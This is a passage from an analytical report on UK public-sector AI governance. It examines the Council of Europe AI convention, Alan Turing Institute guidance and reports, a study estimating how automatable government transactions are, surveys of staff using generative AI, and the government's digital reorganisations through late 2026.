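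By late October 2026 the convention had 21 signatories but only one ratification, from the European Union, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. The UK signed on 5 September 2024, the day the convention opened for signature, but has not ratified it. To come into force, the convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, according to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*. The EU is not a member, so its ratification does not count towards the three. The convention would take effect at least three months after meeting these conditions, so it cannot come into force before February 2027.

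HUDERIA has official backing, but the treaty it supports does not yet bind anyone. Even after the treaty comes into force, the UK will not have the obligations of a party until it ratifies.

### Shared expertise for regulators

Dorobantu co-wrote *Common regulatory capacity for AI* (2022), a report on how regulators could oversee AI systems that other people build and how they could use AI in their own work. Mhairi Aitken, a Turing researcher, was the lead author, and Dorobantu is the last of the six authors in LSE's publication list.

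They found that regulators lacked knowledge, technical skills and money, and did not coordinate enough. Some also had trouble changing how they worked. These problems make each other worse. A small regulator may need an AI specialist only a few times a year, so it can't justify a permanent post, and several regulators may study the same type of system separately.

Aitken and her co-authors proposed a common hub that would bring regulators together, train their staff and give them access to a shared pool of experts. They wanted it housed in a politically independent institution with recognised expertise in AI and links to researchers in many fields. The Turing fits that description rather well, so they had an institutional interest in the proposal, but the case for sharing scarce specialists is still good whoever hosts them.

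The report was a proposal with no official force. In February 2024 the government announced £10 million to help regulators develop their AI skills and tools. This addressed the same shortage, but funding regulators is different from giving them a permanent shared staff. The Turing has since moved towards defence, which makes it a less obvious host.

Dorobantu's other two reports, neither of which is binding, address similar questions in finance and trade. The Financial Conduct Authority commissioned *AI in financial services* (2021), in which Florian Ostmann and Dorobantu examined the benefits and risks of AI and argued that transparency was essential to managing the risks. *AI governance and the future of digital trade policy* (2024), by Emily Jones with Dorobantu and six others, set out the UK's options for trade rules that affect AI governance.

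### Does voluntary guidance change anything?

In the well-known paper *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019), Brent Mittelstadt, a philosopher of technology at the Oxford Internet Institute, compared AI development with medicine, from which many AI ethics codes borrow their principles. Doctors share a duty to their patients, a long professional tradition, tested ways of turning principles into practice, and a system that can punish them for misconduct. He argued that AI developers had none of these to the same degree.

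Some experimental evidence supports this. In 2018 Andrew McNamara and two colleagues gave ethical dilemmas to 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. They told some of them to consider the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society. The instruction made no detectable difference to their answers.

Leslie's guide partly answers Mittelstadt's argument. Under the guide, everyone on a public-sector AI project should act as a "fiduciary" of the public interest, in line with the values of the Civil Service. Officials already have duties of this kind, and courts, auditors and Parliament can hold public bodies to account. A team that follows the guide also has to produce assessments, publish some of them and keep a log, which requires much more than reading a code. Where a system processes personal data, the guide's principles of fairness,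 transparency and accountability are also legal duties, and the guide helps a team carry them out.

That reply only works if teams follow the guide, and there is little evidence that they do. The clearest sign of the Turing's influence is in other guidance. The 2025 framework tells teams to keep a process log and suggests a factsheet for each dataset, both features of Leslie's guide, and the Playbook recommends the six types of explanation. This shows that the people who write government guidance have read the Turing's, but not that any project team has changed or abandoned a system because of it. In a later Turing survey, most public-service staff did not report having clear guidance on generative AI at work.

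Making a rule compulsory is not enough either. The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard requires central departments to publish details of the algorithmic tools they use in decisions about the public. By January 2025 the official site had only 33 records, according to the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee. Little happened to departments that were slow to comply.

The ICO's statutory code could be more effective, because the ICO can investigate organisations and fine them for breaking data protection law, and courts can take a code into account. Much will depend on how specific the code is. The council could meet a general duty to be transparent by sending Sara a page about its testing procedures. If the code instead required the council to give her the reasons and data behind her own refusal, she could point out that her former partner had moved out.

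## Automating public-sector work and rebuilding government expertise

Guidance is of little use to a public body if nobody there can follow it. In August 2024, Dorobantu, Margetts and Jonathan Bright, the Turing's head of public services, published an article in *The Political Quarterly* on how government lost its technical staff and what it could gain by rebuilding its expertise. Labour had just come to power with little money to improve public services, which most voters thought were in a bad state.

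Margetts and colleagues conceded that nobody can demonstrate major productivity gains from earlier waves of government technology. They thought AI could do better, and described two ways it might.

The first was to automate small bureaucratic steps. Much of officials' work is deciding whether someone may have a passport, live in the country or claim a benefit. AI could sort the documents, check the photo and pick out the main points of a letter, which would speed up the service and leave officials with less paperwork.

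The second was to make better budget choices. The government was due to spend over £1.2 trillion in 2024–25, and spending in one area affects results in others. For example, children's health services affect how well children do at school. Models that capture these links could help ministers divide the money. The article cites research on Colombia, where better allocation of 10% of public funds could improve the government's performance against its targets by up to 50%. That figure is an upper limit, and presumably a model's estimate, so a finance ministry should not base its plans on it.

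The three discussed the article in February 2025 in *AI and Public Services*, an episode of the podcast UCL Uncovering Politics that also covered the public sector's past failures with IT.

### The study behind the automation figure

According to the article, central government handles about a billion transactions a year with citizens and businesses, around 120 million of which are "highly automatable". Both figures come from eight researchers in the programme, including Margetts and Bright but not Dorobantu.

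In *AI for bureaucratic productivity* (2024), Straub, Hashem and colleagues started with a list of 377 online services run by 57 government organisations. They found transaction volumes for only 118, mostly in records from 2017 or earlier. For the other 259, they estimated the volume from the type of service and the number of visits to its web page. The total was 965 million transactions, but one service, checking whether a vehicle is taxed, accounted for over 600 million. Number plate cameras and insurers make many of those checks, so officials never handle a good part of the "billion".

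The more useful figure is 143 million, the number of transactions in the 201 services where somebody has to make a decision. For each service, a researcher read the web page, followed the application process and identified the tasks officials would have to do from an international list of 193 work tasks. The average service had seven tasks. The team then classed each task as routine (repetitive and governed by rules) or non-routine, and called a service highly automatable if at least three-quarters of its tasks were routine.

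In all, 149 services passed, including every service at the two driving agencies. Appeals against visa decisions scored among the lowest. The services that passed handle about 120 million of the 143 million transactions, or 84%.

Saving one minute on each of those 120 million transactions would free two million hours a year. At about 1,690 working hours per person, that is roughly 1,200 years of full-time work, or about a quarter of 1% of the annual working time of some 500,000 civil servants. Saving a minute on all 143 million would free 2.4 million hours, or about 1,400 years. Saving ten minutes on each of the 120 million would free 2.4% of working time. The one-minute saving is only an illustration, as nobody timed the transactions.

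Technical automatability also leaves out a good deal:

- The score counts tasks, not time. If a benefits officer spends five minutes on seven routine steps and an hour on one difficult judgment, the service scores very highly even though AI could take over little of the work.
- Routine tasks are by definition the ones that programmers can most easily write rules for. A high score is therefore as good an argument for ordinary software as for AI, and ordinary software may already be doing the job. Straub and colleagues had no measure of how much was already automated.
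- Mistakes take time to fix. Suppose automation caused one extra error in every 100 of the 120 million transactions, and each took an official 100 minutes to put right. The corrections would use up the whole saving of one minute per transaction, before counting any harm to the people affected.
- A service can be easy to automate and still need a person, because the law requires one or because applicants need somebody to talk to.

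The transaction volumes are also less certain than they look. Straub and colleagues point out that only 99 million of the 965 million transactions are estimates, so errors in those estimates hardly affect the total. Such errors could matter more for the 143 million, since many of the estimated transactions could be among them.

On the other hand, the study leaves out most of the public sector, including the NHS, the police and local councils. It also counts new applications but not the work of maintaining existing arrangements. For example, it includes about 444,000 new claims a year for Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit, but not the work on almost 1.4 million existing ones. Straub and colleagues are confident that a full count would reach tens of billions.

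Their most practical finding is that a tool for automating a step shared by many services would outlast any particular service. More than 100 services share the same few steps, such as checking that information is accurate and filing it. The services themselves come and go quickly, partly because of events such as Brexit and the pandemic, so a system built for one service may soon be obsolete.

### What staff already do with AI

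Many public-sector workers have taken up AI tools on their own initiative, before their organisation has adopted any. The programme's researchers call this bottom-up adoption. Dorobantu was not an author of either of the surveys that measured it.

*Generative AI is already widespread in the Public Sector* (Bright, Enock and colleagues, 2024) reports a November 2023 survey of 938 UK professionals in the NHS, schools, universities, social care and the emergency services. A year after ChatGPT's release, 22% were actively using generative AI at work. The share ranged from 36% in universities to 11% in social care.

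By March 2025 the UK figure had apparently risen to 55%, according to *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 3,362 public-sector workers in ten countries, including 999 in the UK. Only 36% of the UK respondents said their organisation had adopted AI.

The rise from 22% to 55% is probably overstated. The first figure counts current users. The second seems to include former users too, because the regional figures average 68%, the share of the whole sample who "have used" generative AI. About 15% of those who had ever used any kind of AI at work had stopped. If the same was true of generative AI in the UK, current use would have been around 47%, still more than double the 2023 figure.

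The samples also differ. The 2025 survey covered the whole public sector, but education workers, who use AI heavily, made up a smaller share of its UK sample (29%, against 43% in 2023), so the wider coverage does not obviously exaggerate the growth. A bigger worry is that both surveys recruited people through Prolific, a website that pays research participants, and the 2025 results are unweighted. People who take paid online surveys are probably more comfortable with AI than the average nurse or police officer, so the trend is more believable than either percentage.

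In 2025, around 80% of users said generative AI made them more productive, and 67% said it freed up time for more creative or enjoyable work. NHS staff in the earlier survey were especially hopeful. They spent almost half their time on bureaucracy and thought AI, used well, could bring that below 30%, saving about a day a week.

These survey results are opinions rather than measurements. A worker will notice that an email took two minutes to write instead of ten, but may not count the time spent checking it, and often can't tell whether the patient or pupil got a better service. Official statistics don't settle the matter either, because 2023 was too early for generative AI to have had much effect. UK public service productivity grew by 1.4% that year and was still around 4% below its pre-pandemic level. A randomised trial like the one in Colorado that measured time and quality of work would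 be far better evidence than another survey.

The surveys also provide little evidence about the 120 million transactions. More than 70% of generative AI users used it to write emails, and over half used it to read or edit documents. Work with members of the public was the least common use in every profession. Drafting emails faster is useful, but it doesn't automate a transaction such as a passport application.

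### Who would benefit

In their 2024 article, Margetts and colleagues mainly hoped that AI would raise productivity and feared that it would worsen inequity. They cited research that attributed 50–70% of the rise in US wage inequality between 1980 and 2016 to replacing workers with technology without training them for other work. They expected AI to reinforce the trend.

That evidence is about a whole economy. The article describes public services as being in no state for job cuts, and instead proposes what the economist Daron Acemoglu calls a "pro-human" direction for AI, in which the technology helps staff do better work and takes over the tasks they find tedious. But Margetts told Pearson (2025), in *The Risk of Inequity is Always There, Wherever You’ve Got AI*, that AI could cause job losses in the long term, though it was much more likely to remove parts of jobs than whole ones. She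 also said that employers were less likely to retrain people on low incomes.

If AI saves officials time and nobody leaves, the wage bill stays the same. The public then gains only if managers use the time to shorten queues or make better decisions, and the government cannot also count the saved time as a cut in spending.

The article's other concern was digital access. During the pandemic, more than a million children and their families lacked an adequate device or connection at home, and a better chatbot would not have helped them. Research for the Good Things Foundation, a digital inclusion charity, estimated that spending £1.4 billion on digital skills and access would bring £13.7 billion in economic benefits. Even a third of that would comfortably cover the cost.

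One of the article's own ideas has the same problem. The article suggests that language models could ask people simple questions as they use a service, such as what their biggest problem is in seeing a GP, and then analyse the answers centrally. This would be cheap and quick, but people who are offline would not be asked. A health service that relied on the answers might fix its booking app while its phone lines got worse.

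### Has she changed her mind about automation?

The 2024 article puts automating routine work first, although two years earlier MacArthur and colleagues, including Dorobantu, had warned governments against concentrating on automating what people already do well.

The two positions have different targets. The 2022 comment criticised automation as a way to cut costs that moves work and knowledge out of the state. The 2024 article calls for officials to keep their jobs and for the state to understand its own tools. It also quotes the 2022 comment's line about doing "what humans cannot do well" as the principle for its second route, so Dorobantu and Margetts had clearly not abandoned the idea.

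The 2024 article and the 2022 comment are harder to reconcile on priorities. The 2024 article proposes automating tasks that people find "unfulfilling and time-consuming". People may still do these tasks well, and an official can check a passport photo without difficulty. A department with ten data scientists has to decide whether they should build a photo checker or a model of how its budget affects other departments, and the 2022 comment clearly favours the model.

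A rough calculation also suggests that spending the budget better would be worth much more than saving officials' time. If an official costs £50,000 a year (an assumption for illustration), 1,200 years of work are worth £60 million. Spending £1.2 trillion 1% better would be worth £12 billion, 200 times as much. Even if each transaction took ten minutes less, better spending would be worth 20 times as much as the time saved.

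But the second route is much less certain. Officials can test a photo checker in weeks, but they might need years to find out whether a model improved a budget, and no model will change ministers' political reasons for spending money. Generative AI had made clerical work easier to automate since 2022, and a new government short of money needed quick results. Starting with routine work therefore makes sense, but stopping there would be a mistake, particularly if departments bought the automation from outside and lost still more of their own expertise.

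### How government lost its expertise, and five ways to rebuild it

The authors argue that over the past 50 years government came to depend on "systems integrators", global computer services companies that build custom systems under long, expensive contracts. Each contract moved more technical knowledge out of the departments. The companies still have influence over the old systems, and government now also relies on the big Silicon Valley firms for cloud computing and language models. Margetts and colleagues add that the National Audit Office, which audits government spending, found that generalist leaders who lack the relevant expertise make most decisions about digital change.

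Besides affecting the price of a contract, a lack of in-house specialists may leave a department unable to switch supplier when a system fails, because only the current supplier knows how the system fits together.

The authors made five recommendations, which Margetts and colleagues set out as a roadmap:

1. Bring the central digital teams together in one centre of expertise. These were the Government Digital Service (GDS), which ran government websites, the Central Digital and Data Office, and the Incubator for AI, which builds AI tools for departments.
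2. Give every large department and agency a digital leader at the highest level, such as a director-general, with a digital centre of its own. The central team could lend it staff and help adapt tools to its work.
3. Set up a unit responsible for citizens' digital access, and treat access as a "critical public service".
4. Guide the staff who are already using AI, including those in local government.
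5. Pay for research and development with new partners who can give independent advice, perhaps through an innovation fund.

The second is probably the most important, because the department that pays a benefit has most of the knowledge needed to automate claims for it. It is also the hardest, because appointing a new director-general does not raise the pay of the engineers below them to private-sector levels.

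### What the government had done by late 2026

The first recommendation matches a plan the government announced days after the July 2024 election, to merge the three teams into an expanded GDS within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The article came out the following month and welcomed the plan, which therefore can't be credited to it. In September 2025 Margetts told Pearson that Labour had created a strong centre, but that the focus was always on productivity gains and too little on the investment needed to get them.

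MPs were harsher in June 2026, when the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Rewiring the state* found no clear plan for turning the government's digital vision into reality. The public sector was spending over £26 billion a year on digital technology and employed nearly 100,000 digital and data professionals, but still needed more of the right people and more technical skill among its leaders. The committee listed the government's supposed £45 billion annual saving from digitisation under "hype". The 2024 article had repeated a similar estimate, by the Tony Blair Institute and an AI company, that AI could save £40 billion a year.

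After Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026, he merged DSIT, the digital centre's parent department, with the business department and returned responsibility for "digital" to the culture department. Civil Service World's *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives ‘digital’ back to DCMS* (2026) reported that this raised questions about where GDS would go. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), published the next day, listed a OneGov Delivery Agency among the changes at the centre of government. Burnham also scrapped the planned digital ID. *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026) described responsibility for technology policy as scattered across government, which is close to the problem the first recommendation was meant to solve.

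Ministers' reply to the committee did not resolve this. According to UK Parliament's *Government unable to say how much it spends on digital transformation* (October 2026), they did not engage with the committee's call for a Government Chief Digital Officer at the rank of permanent secretary, the top grade in the civil service. The post would have been more senior than anything in the 2024 article, but it had the same purpose of putting someone with technical knowledge where decisions are made. The government also said its financial systems could not produce annual figures for digital spending.

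The government did agree to write a strategy for ending its dependence on particular suppliers, partly by strengthening its own capacity. It also promised an action plan by the end of 2026 for a taskforce on old computer systems. Both are still plans, but they are a more direct response than another reorganisation would be to the causes that Margetts, Dorobantu and Bright identified.

The fourth recommendation is guidance for staff. The government published its Generative AI Framework in January 2024, but in the March 2025 survey only 8% of UK respondents had heard of it, and 65% were concerned about a lack of guidance. The true share who know the framework may be lower than 8%, because 9% of American respondents also said they knew it. Esnaashari and colleagues suggest working through supervisors, who use AI more than their staff and know more about the rules, and attaching guidance to the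 AI tools. Attaching guidance to the tools requires employers to provide them, and most UK respondents did not say that their employer had adopted any.

The fifth recommendation called for new research partners, but by autumn 2025 the Turing, an existing partner, was pulling back from policy research.
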